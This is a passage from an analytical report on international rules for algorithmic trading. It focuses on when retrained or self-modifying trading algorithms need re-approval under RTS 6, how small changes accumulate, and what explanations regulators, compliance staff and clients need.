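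A non-binding review can still have consequences for an individual firm. The FCA confirmed in a freedom of information response, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), that it had used attestations with two firms. An attestation is a formal statement, usually from a senior manager, that the firm has done or will do what the regulator asked. The duty itself came from RTS 6, and the regulator discovered through the review that a firm was falling short of it.

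British reform has so far concentrated on exchanges. In July 2026 the FCA consulted on changes to the equity market rules that would move provisions of RTS 7, the standard for trading venues, into its Handbook and revoke RTS 8, which covers market-making agreements. RTS 6 is not among the affected texts listed in A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*. It might one day be moved into the Handbook in the same way, which would make it easier for the FCA to amend.

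### The United States

US rules depend on the type of instrument and mostly apply to the intermediary between the trader and the market. For shares, the main one is Rule 15c3-5, the "market access rule", which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. It requires brokers that have direct access to an exchange, or give their customers access, to maintain risk controls and supervisory procedures. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over the risk controls. In the example, the rule binds the US broker, not the Amsterdam firm, but it affects the firm when the broker rejects an order or asks how the algorithm works.

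In 2015 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, published Regulatory Notice 15-09, which suggests practices for developing, testing and supervising trading algorithms. The notice is guidance, but FINRA's general rule that members must supervise their business is binding. A firm that followed none of the suggestions would not automatically break a rule, but after an accident it would struggle to show that its supervision had been reasonable.

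The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) once planned to regulate futures traders more directly. Regulation AT, proposed in 2015, would have required certain firms that trade by algorithm to register, test their systems and maintain risk controls. The most disputed part would have made them keep their source code, which traders regarded as their most valuable secret, available to the authorities without a subpoena. A revised version in 2016 added some protection, but the CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020, so it never had legal force.

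Later that year the CFTC adopted three principles on electronic trading. They require futures exchanges to have rules that prevent and reduce disruption, to apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, and to notify the CFTC of significant disruptions. The principles bind exchanges, so they affect traders indirectly, through the exchange's rules and its limits on their orders. The CFTC thus dropped a proposal that would have let officials look inside an algorithm and chose one that limits the algorithm's effects on the market.

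### Hong Kong, Singapore, Australia and China

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission sets requirements for algorithmic trading in paragraph 18 and Schedule 7 of its Code of Conduct. These requirements took effect in 2014. The code is not legislation, but the commission can take a breach into account when deciding whether a firm is fit to hold a licence.

In Singapore, the exchange's rules require its trading members to run automatic checks on orders before execution. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk at all financial institutions. The guidelines would cover all uses of AI, including trading models, but as guidelines they would not be binding law even once final.

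Australia relies on binding market integrity rules, which the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) makes for firms that trade on the country's exchanges. The 2017 rules for securities markets contain a part on automated order processing. ASIC's Regulatory Guide 241 explains how ASIC interprets these rules, but it is only guidance.

China places duties on the trader itself. The China Securities Regulatory Commission's provisions on programme trading in securities took effect in October 2024, and a similar set for futures followed a year later. Both are formally trial rules but already binding. Investors must report before they begin programme trading, and in the securities market the report includes the type and main content of the strategy. India's rules also address the algorithm's logic, distinguishing "white-box" algorithms, whose logic users can see, from "black-box"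 ones.

### Whether the firm is a bank

A bank that trades by algorithm must follow the same market rules as other firms, and its banking supervisor also has expectations. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and the largest investment firms, set these out in 2018 in supervisory statement SS5/18. The PRA uses the statement to judge whether a firm meets the rules on governance and risk management, but a supervisory statement is not itself a rule.

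Unlike RTS 6, the PRA's SS5/18 also covers spot foreign exchange, the purchase of one currency with another for prompt delivery. RTS 6 leaves it out because it covers only financial instruments as MiFID II defines them. A currency dealer whose pricing models recalibrate all day might therefore fall outside RTS 6 for its spot trading but within SS5/18 if it is a bank.

It is less clear whether SS5/18 also matters to firms outside the PRA's remit. Grant Thornton's *Firms urged to act as FCA review reveals shortfalls* argues that the FCA's 2025 review drew on SS5/18 as well as RTS 6, and in effect held principal trading firms to the standards of PRA-regulated institutions. But the FCA describes its review as an assessment against RTS 6 and does not mention SS5/18. Trading firms outside the PRA's remit can use SS5/18 as a source of good practice, but they have no duty to follow it.

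Banks also have to consider model-risk guidance, which covers all kinds of models. In the United States, this is SR 26-2, which the banking agencies issued in April 2026.

### Whether an AI law applies

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 as a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. A learned price forecast fits this definition easily, while a program that only follows rules written by people generally does not. Under the definition, a system "may" adapt after deployment, so a model that a firm trained once and never changed can also qualify.

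The Act's strictest duties for permitted systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a machine or a medical device, or a safety component of one, or because its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive purposes. Trading is not on that list, which covers only two financial uses: assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk or setting prices for their life and health insurance.

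Annex III probably omits trading algorithms because it protects people's access to things they need. In a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's legal provisions, the European Union justifies the financial entries by the danger of discrimination and harm to people's livelihoods. A trading algorithm normally handles anonymous orders and makes no decisions about individuals. The European Union also states in the recital that systems for calculating banks' capital requirements should not be high-risk, although errors in them could threaten a bank's stability.

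The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples for applying the list, supports the same conclusion. It excludes from the category even a system that decides whether an individual may borrow to trade, using existing securities as collateral, because such credit is not an essential service. The omission of trading therefore should not be read as a finding that trading algorithms are safe. The result is still odd, since a small lender's credit-scoring model will face stricter AI-specific duties than a program that can move a share's price across Europe.

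ESMA confirms that algorithmic trading is not currently on the list of high-risk uses but notes that the list is reviewed annually. Some lighter duties can already apply. If an AI system, such as a chatbot that takes orders from retail clients, interacts directly with people, Article 50 requires that they know they are dealing with AI. A program that only sends orders to an exchange has no such contact. Where the Act applies, ESMA expects firms to build its requirements into the governance arrangements they already need under RTS 6.

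Firms must also help their staff to understand AI, though this duty became lighter in 2026. The European Union's amended Article 4 still obliges providers and users of AI systems to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, but they no longer have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* describes a shift of responsibility towards the Commission and member states, which are to support firms, but the legal text leaves firms with more responsibility than this suggests.

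The same amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. Cooley notes that the main transparency duties in Article 50 kept their original date of 2 August 2026. The delay does not affect an ordinary trading algorithm, which was never on the high-risk list, but a bank that also scores borrowers with AI has 16 more months to comply with the high-risk duties.

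### The main instruments compared

| Instrument | Whom it binds or addresses | Legal force | AI or explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiFID II, Article 17 | EU investment firms, banks and some exchange members | Law, through national legislation | No AI; supervisors may demand a description of strategies |
| RTS 6 (EU) | The same firms | Binding regulation | No AI; compliance staff need a general understanding of algorithms |
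| ESMA briefing | National supervisors and firms | Non-binding guidance | Both |
| AI Act | Providers and users of AI systems | Binding regulation | AI throughout; trading not high-risk |
| RTS 6 (UK) | UK investment firms | Binding rule | As in the EU version |
| FCA review, 2025 | Principal trading firms | No new requirements | No AI; repeats the duty of general understanding |
| SS5/18 | PRA-regulated firms | Supervisory expectations | No section on AI |
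| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Brokers with market access | Binding rule | Neither |
| FINRA Notice 15-09 | Brokers | Guidance | No AI; suggests a plain summary of each strategy |
| CFTC principles | Futures exchanges | Binding rule | Neither |
| Regulation AT | Nobody | Withdrawn in 2020 | No AI; would have opened source code to officials |
| Hong Kong Code of Conduct | Licensed firms | Code that affects fitness for a licence | No section on AI |
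| Singapore AI guidelines | Financial institutions | Consultation, November 2025 | Both |
| Australian market integrity rules, 2017 | Exchange participants | Binding rule | No section on AI |
| Chinese programme-trading provisions | Programme traders and their brokers | Binding, on trial | No section on AI; traders report their strategy |

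## Deciding when a self-modified algorithm must be approved again

Under RTS 6, a firm must approve a trading algorithm before using it and again after a substantial update. A self-modifying algorithm can change every night without anyone proposing an update, so the firm has to decide in advance how much change it will accept before it tests and approves the algorithm again. It first needs to know what counts as one algorithm.

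### What counts as one algorithm

Firms have long disagreed about what counts as an algorithm. Some Dutch trading firms held that an algorithm should always contain a whole strategy and work independently of other algorithms, while others used the same algorithm in several strategies and regarded a strategy as a combination of algorithms (AFM, *Algorithmic trading*, 2021). The definition affects testing, because programs that behave well separately may not do so together. The AFM encouraged each firm to pick a definition and apply it consistently from development to deployment.

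ESMA proposed common definitions of "algorithm" and "strategy" in its 2026 briefing. An algorithm is any program that determines at least one parameter of an order. A strategy is decision logic that one or more algorithms carry out to pursue a defined objective, such as market making. Each strategy must produce observable trading behaviour, and the firm must be able to test the strategy and distinguish it from its other strategies.

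Suppose the Amsterdam firm makes markets in 500 shares on several exchanges. One algorithm sets its quotes, another hedges the resulting positions, and both use a price forecast from the same learned model. The firm could list all this as a single strategy, or list every combination of share and exchange separately and end up with thousands of entries, but ESMA warns against both extremes.

If the firm treats all its trading as one strategy, good results in 490 shares can hide a fault in the other ten. A supervisor who finds suspicious orders in one of those ten will struggle to tell which decision logic produced them. If the firm splits its trading into thousands of strategies, one retraining of the shared model counts as thousands of separate changes. Each may look too small to need approval, and nobody tests their combined effect. ESMA does not say how many strategies are reasonable. A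 sensible division would group shares in which the algorithm behaves similarly, for instance by separating heavily traded shares from thinly traded ones.

Deloitte, which advises firms on these rules, predicts in its commentary *Mind the Gaps* that supervisors will want proof that a firm has validated each strategy individually, even if it tests several together. ESMA does not say this outright, but the prediction follows fairly naturally from the requirement that firms be able to test and distinguish each strategy.

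The FCA found that most of the ten British firms in its 2025 review kept complete inventories of their algorithms. Many recorded each algorithm's intended behaviour, its owner, the people approved to operate it and the markets it traded on, and some added its risk limits. The description of intended behaviour is especially useful for a self-modifying algorithm because it gives reviewers something stable to compare each new version with. The inventory should also show which version the firm last tested and which algorithms depend on which model. Without a record of these dependencies, a firm that retrains a forecasting model used for both quoting and hedging may not notice that it has changed the hedging too.

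### When a retrained algorithm becomes a new one

In 2023 the AFM asked when an updated trading algorithm becomes a new algorithm. Adding or removing a feature, or retraining the model, can change the forecasts, which will probably make the algorithm trade differently. The AFM raised the question because firms must test their algorithms and identify the algorithm behind each trade in their reports to supervisors. It left the question open for discussion.

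A firm can seldom tell whether an algorithm needs new approval by inspecting the model because, according to the same study, it may be too complex for anyone to predict how it will trade. Comparing the old and new weights shows that something has changed, but not whether the change matters, so the firm has to compare how the two versions behave.

ESMA's briefing answers a slightly different question. It does not say when an algorithm becomes new, but it does say when a change is material, which is what determines whether the firm must test again. A change is material if it could affect how an algorithm, system or strategy behaves, how much risk it carries or whether it complies with the rules. ESMA then lists changes after which it would be good practice to consider retesting:

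- changes to how the algorithm determines price, timing or quantity
- changes to how it executes orders, such as new order types
- use in new instruments, venues or asset classes
- changes to risk controls, such as thresholds or kill functionality
- changes to data feeds, outside providers or trading systems
- retraining or modifying machine-learning components

The definition and the list are not fully consistent. Read literally, the definition covers almost every retraining, because firms retrain a model to change its forecasts. ESMA also says that testing is required after each material change, so a firm that retrains nightly would have to test nightly. But if everything on the list always required a new test, there would be no point in advising firms to "consider" one. The more workable reading is that the firm should assess whether each retraining is a material change and be able to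 show how it reached its answer.

### Duties and good practice

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, known as RTS 6, uses the terms "substantial update", "material update" and "material change" in different articles without defining any of them. ESMA treats "material change" and "substantial update" as the same thing.

| What the firm does | Status |
|---|---|
| Sets up procedures for approving updates | Duty, RTS 6 Article 1 |
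| Has a person designated by senior management authorise each substantial update | Duty, Article 5 |
| Tests further after substantial changes to the trading system or its access to a venue | Duty, Article 5 |
| Records when each material change happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it | Duty, Article 5 |
| Has a designated person review each material change before it goes live | Duty, Article 11 |
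| Tells the responsible traders, compliance and risk management about changes in functionality | Duty, Article 11 |
| Treats any change that may alter behaviour, risk or compliance as material | Non-binding interpretation by ESMA |
| Prevents small recalibrations from adding up to an untested change | Non-binding expectation |
| Considers a new test after retraining | Good practice |

The classification of a retraining is especially important under Article 11, which requires a person to review a material change before it goes live. An automatic check is not enough, so a material retraining cannot be deployed automatically overnight. The depth of the review must be proportionate to the size of the change, so a modest retraining may get a short review but still needs one.

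The authorisation and testing duties in Article 5 apply only to algorithms that lead to order execution. The European Commission explains in a recital that it meant to exempt algorithms that only make investment decisions and whose orders people execute by hand. The duty to record material changes has no such exemption.

This record-keeping duty is hard to apply to a program that changes itself, because the record must identify the person who made the change. When a scheduled job refits the weights, nobody has made the change in the ordinary sense, and RTS 6 does not specify whom to name. The firm could name the person responsible for the retraining schedule, but it should decide this before anything goes wrong. The record must also describe the nature of the change. An entry such as "weights updated" would be accurate but nearly useless, while a measure of how much the algorithm's decisions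 have changed would help a later investigator.

Article 10 of RTS 7 also requires exchanges to have members certify, before each deployment or substantial update, that they have tested the algorithm to avoid disorderly trading, and explain how they tested it. If every nightly retraining were a substantial update, the Amsterdam firm would have to send every exchange a new certificate each night, which is a practical argument against reading ESMA's definition literally. In 2021 the AFM found that exchanges varied considerably in their rigor and in the explanations they accepted, so a certificate is weak evidence that a firm tested an update well.

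In *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026), the AFM told Dutch firms that, in line with ESMA's briefing, it expects a consistent definition of a trading algorithm and of when a material change has occurred. It also said it would request validation reports from a number of firms and banks in the third quarter of 2026. It no longer expects interim notifications, so firms notify it only when they start or stop algorithmic trading on a Dutch venue. The AFM will therefore usually learn how a firm classified a retraining only afterwards, from the firm's own documents.

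### How small changes add up

Suppose the firm retrains its forecasting model every night and uses a replay set, a fixed set of 10,000 recorded market situations, to decide whether the new version needs a full test. The firm runs the previous night's version and the new version on every situation and counts how often their decisions differ. If they differ in under 1.5% of situations, the new version goes live without the full test.

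The rule looks cautious, but it compares each version only with the one before it. Let V₀ be the version the firm last tested, V₁ the version after one night, and so on. Let d(A, B) be the share of situations in which versions A and B decide differently. V₀ and V₂₀ can differ in a situation only if the decision changed on at least one of the 20 nights. Therefore

d(V₀, V₂₀) ≤ d(V₀, V₁) + d(V₁, V₂) + … + d(V₁₉, V₂₀) < 20 × 1.5% = 30%

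After 20 nights, up to 30% of decisions may differ from those of the last tested version, although the rule has never required a test.

The total reaches 30% only if no decision changes more than once. If the changes fell at random and the algorithm could only buy or not buy, some would reverse earlier ones and the expected total would be about 23%. In practice the total might be much lower, because the same borderline decisions tend to flip back and forth. The changes are most likely to accumulate when the market keeps moving in one direction and each retraining pushes the weights the same way.

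The two-feature regression from the start of the report shows how this happens. Its weights were w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, and it bought when x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = −0.1. Suppose w₁ falls by 0.075 each night while w₂ stays the same. The algorithm still buys for those inputs after each of the first 16 nights. On the 17th night w₁ reaches 0.725, the weighted sum drops to −0.01, and the algorithm stops buying, even though the weights never changed much in a single night.

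The firm can close the gap by comparing each new version with the last tested version. If the difference reaches 1.5%, the new version stays out of the market until the firm has tested and approved it. The newly tested version then becomes the reference. If the algorithm changes a different 1% of its decisions every night, the original rule never requires a test, but the corrected rule requires one on the second night, when the difference reaches 2%.

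If testing every other night is too expensive, the firm could raise the limit for the total difference to 5% and keep the 1.5% limit between successive nights as an alarm for sudden changes. Every live version would then match a tested one in more than 95% of the replayed situations. Neither RTS 6 nor ESMA gives a figure, so the firm has to justify its own. It could do this by running the full test on some versions below the limit. If one fails, the limit is too high. According to the FCA, some firms already have processes for finding material changes that staff failed to recognise as such.

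The comparison also requires the firm to store the tested version rather than overwrite its weights. Each version that passes becomes the new reference, so a long series of approved changes can still take the algorithm far from its original purpose. Reviewers should also compare each version with the intended behaviour recorded in the inventory.

### What the replay set can miss

A small overall difference can hide a large change in the situations that matter most. If only 100 of the 10,000 situations come from stressed markets, the algorithm could change its decision in every one of them and the overall difference would be just 1%. Similarly, if the 500 shares contribute equally to the replay set, every decision about five of them could change and the overall difference would be 1%. The firm can reduce this problem by setting separate limits for stressed markets and for each group of shares.

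If the firm compares only whether the algorithm buys, the count also does not capture changes in order size, such as an increase from 100 shares to 10,000. Even if the firm compares quantities too, replaying situations separately does not show how one decision affects the next. An algorithm that buys slightly more often may build up a large position during the day and then behave quite differently because of it.

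Like a backtest, a replay cannot show whether a new version has learned to profit by moving the market. It also cannot detect a change outside the algorithm. If a data provider starts calculating trading volume differently, replaying old recordings will show no difference between yesterday's version and today's, even though both will now trade differently in the live market. This is a good reason for ESMA to include data feeds in its list.

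A fixed replay set also becomes outdated. When the firm replaces it, it should run the last tested version on the new set as well, so that new versions are still compared with the same reference. An algorithm that learns continuously has no nightly versions to compare. The firm can save a copy of the weights every hour and compare the copies, but this does not check what the algorithm does between copies.

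### Freezing, approving each version or approving a range

A firm can avoid running untested versions by freezing the live model between approvals. It may retrain in the background as often as it likes, but the live version stays the same until someone approves a replacement. The firm always knows which version it tested, and retraining cannot gradually change the live algorithm. This is probably the safest approach for a reinforcement-learning program that chooses its own actions, because the program then learns only in a simulator.

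The drawback of freezing a model is that its forecasts get stale as the market changes, which is expensive for a market maker. Even an unchanged algorithm can therefore begin to trade badly. A firm has probably kept a model frozen for too long if forecast errors rise steadily before each release or traders start correcting the forecasts by hand. Another warning sign is that each release changes so much at once that reviewers cannot tell which change caused which effect.

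Approving each retraining follows RTS 6 most closely, since a designated person reviews every version before it goes live. This works well when a firm has a few models and retrains them weekly or monthly. Some firms in the FCA's review had a senior manager approve every change, material or not, and the FCA considered this good practice. The FCA does not report how often those firms changed their algorithms, which greatly affects how much work approval takes. A firm that retrains 60 models a night and spends two minutes approving each one would need two hours before the market opens.

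Under that pressure, approval easily becomes a formality. Reviewers never reject a version, approve one after another within seconds, and cannot say what changed. A firm in this position would be better off approving fewer versions and reviewing each one properly.

The remaining option is to approve a bounded range of change in advance. The firm tests and approves the retraining procedure and sets limits on how far a new version may move from the tested one. Versions within the limits go live automatically. If a version exceeds them, the firm keeps using the last acceptable version and a person reviews the new one. This keeps the forecast up to date and reserves human review for unusual changes, and it may be the only practical option for a model that recalibrates during the day. The firm has to test the retraining procedure as well as a single version, which at a bank also raises model validation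 questions.

This option has the weakest legal basis. Neither RTS 6 nor ESMA's briefing mentions approval of a range. A firm can argue that a new version within the range is not a further material change, because the firm has already reviewed and authorised every change within that range. A supervisor could reply that a new version may still alter the algorithm's behaviour, which is all ESMA's definition requires. The firm's argument is much stronger if it has tested versions at the edges of the range and not just one in the middle.

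The limits must apply to behaviour, because limits on individual weights can still allow large changes in behaviour. For example, a logistic regression might have 500 features that all equal 1 at some moment, and a forecast of 50%. Raising every weight by 0.01 would raise the weighted sum by 5 and the forecast to 99%. The trading limits that Article 8 of RTS 6 requires before deployment cannot replace limits on behaviour. They cover the number of instruments and venues, the price, value and number of orders, and the size of positions, so an algorithm could reverse all its decisions and still stay within them.

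A range is too wide if versions inside it trade very differently, or if full tests find faults in versions that went live automatically. If versions keep hitting the limits and the firm widens the limits without finding out why, the range no longer constrains the algorithm.

Firms can combine these approaches, for example by allowing small nightly updates within a range and requiring full approval for a new feature, a different reward or a new market. Many of the firms the FCA reviewed already gave an algorithm entering a new market the same review and approval as a newly developed one, even if it had run elsewhere for years.

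## What must be explained, and to whom

Before approving a new version of an algorithm, a reviewer needs some explanation of what it does. A compliance officer needs one to question the developers, and an investigator needs one to find out why the algorithm sent a particular order. RTS 6 sets no explicit standard for such explanations. European regulators have derived one from older duties, and trading firms dispute how much it should require.

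### Explaining the system and explaining one order

An explanation can cover how a model behaves in general or why it produced one particular output. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), calls the first global explainability and the second local explainability.

The two-feature regression from the start of the report shows the difference between explaining a model and explaining a single order. In general, the model predicts a rise when waiting buy orders exceed sell orders or when the price has been rising. For the single order, with weights of 2 and 3, the surplus of buy orders contributed 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to the weighted sum and the falling price contributed 3 × (−0.1) = −0.3. The total was positive, so the algorithm bought.

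After retraining, the first weight was 0.5 and the contributions became 0.2 and −0.3, so the algorithm did not buy. The general description fits both versions, so it does not explain why they acted differently. A firm with a self-modifying algorithm therefore also has to explain the change. In this case, the surplus of buy orders predicted prices less well in the newer data.

Explaining a forecast may not explain the order that followed it. Suppose the algorithm bid for 4,000 shares and cancelled the bid three seconds later. The contributions of the model's inputs show why it forecast a rise, but the rules around the model determined the size of the bid and the cancellation. A reinforcement-learning program may have no such rules. The firm could say that the program chose the action with the highest expected reward, but that is true of nearly every order such a program sends, so it would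 not help an investigator decide whether the bid was genuine.

### What each audience needs

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues associate general explanations mainly with developers, validators and regulators, and explanations of single outputs with customers, such as people refused a bank loan. Trading does not fit this division well. The other party to a trade on an exchange is usually anonymous and has no claim to an explanation, while a regulator's investigation often starts with a few suspicious orders. In *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*, a news release on its 2023 study, the regulator AFM said it expected firms to be able to explain why they had sent orders to the market.

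| Audience | What they have to do | Explanation they need |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Find and correct faults | Technical detail on the model, on single errors and on the effect of each retraining |
| Compliance staff | Question traders and developers, follow up alerts | A plain general account with known weaknesses, and help with particular orders |
| Senior managers | Approve the annual self-assessment | The algorithm's purpose, possible losses and likely failures, and who can stop it |
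| Supervisors | Judge compliance and investigate conduct | A general account of each strategy, and reasons for particular orders |
| Clients | Accept or contest a result | The main reasons for that result, in plain words |

An accurate description can be useless to its reader. A compliance officer who hears that a model is "an ensemble of 400 decision trees fitted to minimise log loss" learns very little. The officer would learn more from hearing that the model forecasts the price one second ahead, mainly from orders waiting to be filled, that the algorithm never holds more than 1,000 shares, and that the forecasts are least reliable just after news. The officer could then ask what the algorithm does when news breaks.

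More detail does not necessarily help either. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules at once, while the models the AFM studied often had hundreds or thousands of features. They also cite four factors from Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute for deciding how much explanation is enough: what needs explaining, who the audience is, how much depends on the model and how complex the model is.

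The Swiss regulator FINMA made explainability a key point for banks in its December 2024 guidance on AI, according to cdbf.ch's *Explainability of an AI system*. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that FINMA examined explainability in greater depth where firms had to justify decisions to investors, clients, employees, auditors or FINMA itself. It looked at what drove the results or how the application behaved under different conditions.

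Dealers have clients to satisfy, unlike firms that trade only with their own money. In FMSB's example, a dealer offered a client a worse price because the client had been trading less. The client might accept the explanation that it would have received the better price if its trading had not halved. A complete account of the pricing model would be harder to follow and would show the client how to exploit it.

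An explanation also helps only if its audience can question it. The AFM lists a "knowledge gap" among the risks it found in the literature. In its account, supervisors may fall so far behind firms in machine learning expertise, and compliance staff so far behind traders, that they cannot challenge what they are told.

### What Article 2 of RTS 6 supports

Article 2 of RTS 6 requires a firm to ensure that its compliance staff have at least a general understanding of how its algorithms operate. They must also be in continuous contact with colleagues who have detailed technical knowledge. ESMA concludes from this that algorithms "should be explainable" and that firms must be able to explain adequately how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

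The reasoning is presumably that compliance staff cannot understand an algorithm that nobody can explain to them. This is sound, but it shows only that someone must be able to explain the algorithm to them in general terms. A compliance officer can know what a neural network forecasts, which data it learned from, what limits apply and when it tends to fail, even if nobody can say why it forecast a particular rise. Article 2 therefore does not support a duty to explain every order or a ban on opaque models.

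ESMA's demand that firms explain how AI affects decisions could cover individual decisions, which would go further than Article 2. ESMA does not say who should receive the explanation or what would make it adequate. Contact with technical experts would achieve little if they could not explain what the algorithm had done, which supports ESMA's demand. But Article 2 requires the experts to have detailed knowledge of the systems, and an engineer may know everything about how a network works and still be unable to give a useful reason for one of its outputs.

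Article 3 offers better support for explaining particular orders. It requires risk and compliance staff to have enough knowledge of the firm's strategies, skill to follow up automatic alerts, and authority to challenge those responsible for trading that seems disorderly or abusive. An alert usually concerns specific orders, and an officer who cannot obtain the reasons for those orders can hardly challenge those responsible. This argument applies only to suspicious orders, which are a small share of the total.

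### Other duties that opacity makes harder to meet

Articles 2 and 3 both appear in the AFM's 2023 list of RTS 6 provisions that a lack of explainability might affect. The AFM suggests that a "general understanding" arguably includes the basics of machine learning, such as what follows from choosing a neural network instead of a linear regression. Its other three examples concern the algorithm's behaviour:

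- Article 5(4): testing methods must ensure that an algorithm does not behave in an unintended manner.
- Article 7(1): firms must test for this in an environment separate from live trading.
- Article 13: firms must have automated surveillance to detect market manipulation.

None of these articles requires an explanation, but if nobody can tell from the model how it will trade, a firm has to run it to find out. The AFM concludes that this puts a large burden on testing, which may have to cover every relevant set of circumstances and include measures of what counts as disorderly or unintended. It also notes that the test environment would have to be realistic enough to show how the algorithm affects other algorithms.

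By April 2026 the AFM had made its concern a supervisory priority. It now expects firms to understand the specific risks of AI, make clear who is accountable, and ensure that their algorithms are "explainable, auditable, and do not act unintentionally". Only the words about unintended behaviour closely follow the binding text of Article 5. The AFM does not define "explainable" here or say who must receive the explanation. Firms meet the separate demand for auditability mainly through their records.

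ESMA wants firms to organise their annual self-assessment by article and state whether they comply with each one. A firm could therefore address explainability under Articles 2, 3 and 5 instead of in a general statement about AI, so that a supervisor can compare its answer with a binding duty.

Firms that buy their algorithms have more trouble giving such answers. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the Bank of England's 2024 survey, in which half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from third parties. Regulators differ on how to treat these models. Japan's guidance for financial institutions accepts that a firm may have to validate a bought model with the best information available, while the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a third-party model unfit for use if the firm does not fully understand it.

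### India's rule for retail investors

India has gone further than the EU by legally classifying algorithms according to whether their logic is disclosed. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's markets regulator, applies this classification to algorithms that retail investors use through their brokers. SEBI's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025) defines a "white box" as an algorithm whose logic is disclosed and replicable, and a "black box" as one whose logic the user does not know and cannot replicate.

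Both kinds need the exchange's permission, and every order must carry an identifier from the exchange. The broker must seek approval for any change to an approved algorithm. The provider of a black box must also register as a research analyst, keep a detailed research report on each algorithm and confirm to the exchanges that it has done so. If the logic changes, the provider must register the algorithm as a new one and write a new report.

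The classification depends more on secrecy than on complexity. Even a two-line rule is a black box if the provider keeps it secret. A neural network with published weights is harder to classify. Anyone with the weights can replicate its output, but a note to SEBI's circular requires that users of a white box be able to see and understand its logic, so the network probably does not qualify as a white box.

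Self-modifying algorithms raise a further problem because SEBI does not define a change in "logic". If the logic is the method and the fixed rules, nightly retraining does not change it. If it includes the learned weights, the provider of a black box retrained nightly would need a new registration and report every night, which would in practice limit retail investors to algorithms that seldom change. SEBI told the exchanges to specify when an algorithm needs fresh approval, so whether retraining requires it depends on their rules.

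The explanation may also never reach the investor, because the circular requires the provider to keep the research report and confirm that it exists, but not to show it to the algorithm's users. It does not specify what the report must contain either. Providers have a legitimate interest in secrecy, and SEBI asked the exchanges for measures to protect it, such as encrypted submissions.

SEBI planned to apply the rule from 1 August 2025, then postponed it to 1 October. Most brokers still needed more time to adapt their systems, so SEBI (2025) set interim deadlines and applied the whole framework to all brokers from 1 April 2026. Brokers that missed the interim deadlines could not take on new retail clients for this kind of trading from 5 January 2026.

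Investors who write their own algorithms need to register them only if they send orders faster than a set threshold. By November 2026 the National Stock Exchange was dealing with attempts to get round the rules, and it warned brokers and algorithm providers not to pass off ordinary customers as "tech-savvy" investors of this kind, according to Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026). A broker must obtain a signed undertaking from each self-programming client, in which the client confirms eligibility and gives up access to the exchange's complaints procedure for losses caused by the algorithm's logic. A broker that fails to do so faces a penalty of ₹5,000 per client, up to a maximum of ₹100,000. It reaches the maximum with 20 clients, so the penalty is a weak deterrent for a large firm.

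SEBI has also been preparing broader rules on AI. It consulted on principles in June 2025. In mid-November 2026 its chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said that detailed guidelines would follow soon and would include mandatory disclosures and human supervision of critical decisions (IANS's *SEBI to issue AI usage guidelines for capital markets, focus on investor protection* (2026)).

### Whether output is enough

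Most of the Dutch firms in the AFM's 2023 study were not very concerned about explainability. They argued that a supervisor should judge any trading algorithm, including one that learns, by its orders, cancellations and trades, however it arrived at them. They have a good case, because an algorithm affects other traders only through what it does in the market, and a model that is easy to explain can still trade badly.

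The FMSB similarly expects efforts to explain models' inner workings to reach practical limits as models become more complex, so it wants firms to put more effort into monitoring outputs and into independent controls outside the AI system. Its minimum requirement is that a firm can reproduce a model's outputs under equivalent conditions. It acknowledges that if AI trading systems became much more autonomous than they are today, limited transparency could make risks to the wider market slower to detect and contain.

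The AFM says that when an algorithm seems to cause disorderly trading, someone must explain its behaviour so that others can judge whether it was legitimate. Firms said their surveillance systems would detect misbehaviour and let them act immediately. The AFM answers that surveillance after the fact does not relieve firms of their duty to ensure beforehand that their algorithms behave properly.

The disagreement is narrower than it appears, because the AFM itself says that output may be the only way to assess an algorithm that is too complex to understand. It raises for discussion the alternative of focusing more on standardised tests of how models behave in different circumstances. It quotes a 2020 paper in which Gary Gensler, who later chaired the SEC, and Lily Bailey suggested that supervisors could pay less attention to how a firm developed a model and more to how the model behaves.

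It is still disputed whether orders alone can show that conduct was legitimate. Suppose two firms each bid for 4,000 shares, sell 100 shares over the next three seconds, and then cancel the bid. Their order records would look the same even if one firm's algorithm cancelled because the price of a related future had fallen, and the other's because it had already sold the 100 shares to traders attracted by the large bid. A long series of such episodes might reveal a pattern, but an investigator with only a few suspicious cases would need to know what prompted each cancellation.

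The firm might establish this without understanding the model's inner workings. If it has kept the right version of the algorithm and its inputs, it can rerun the decision without the fall in the future's price. If the algorithm then leaves the bid in place, the firm has good evidence that the fall caused the cancellation. The reproducibility that FMSB recommends can therefore provide some of the explanation that the AFM wants, although an innocent cause for one cancellation does not prove that the whole strategy is legitimate.

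Firms also have a commercial reason to look beyond outputs. The AFM warns that a firm with a hard-to-follow model may take longer to notice that someone is spoofing its algorithm. Monitoring would show that the forecasts had become less accurate, but it might not show whether the market had changed or another trader was deliberately misleading the model. Retraining is the wrong response if the deception continues.

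### Accepting less explanation in return for other safeguards

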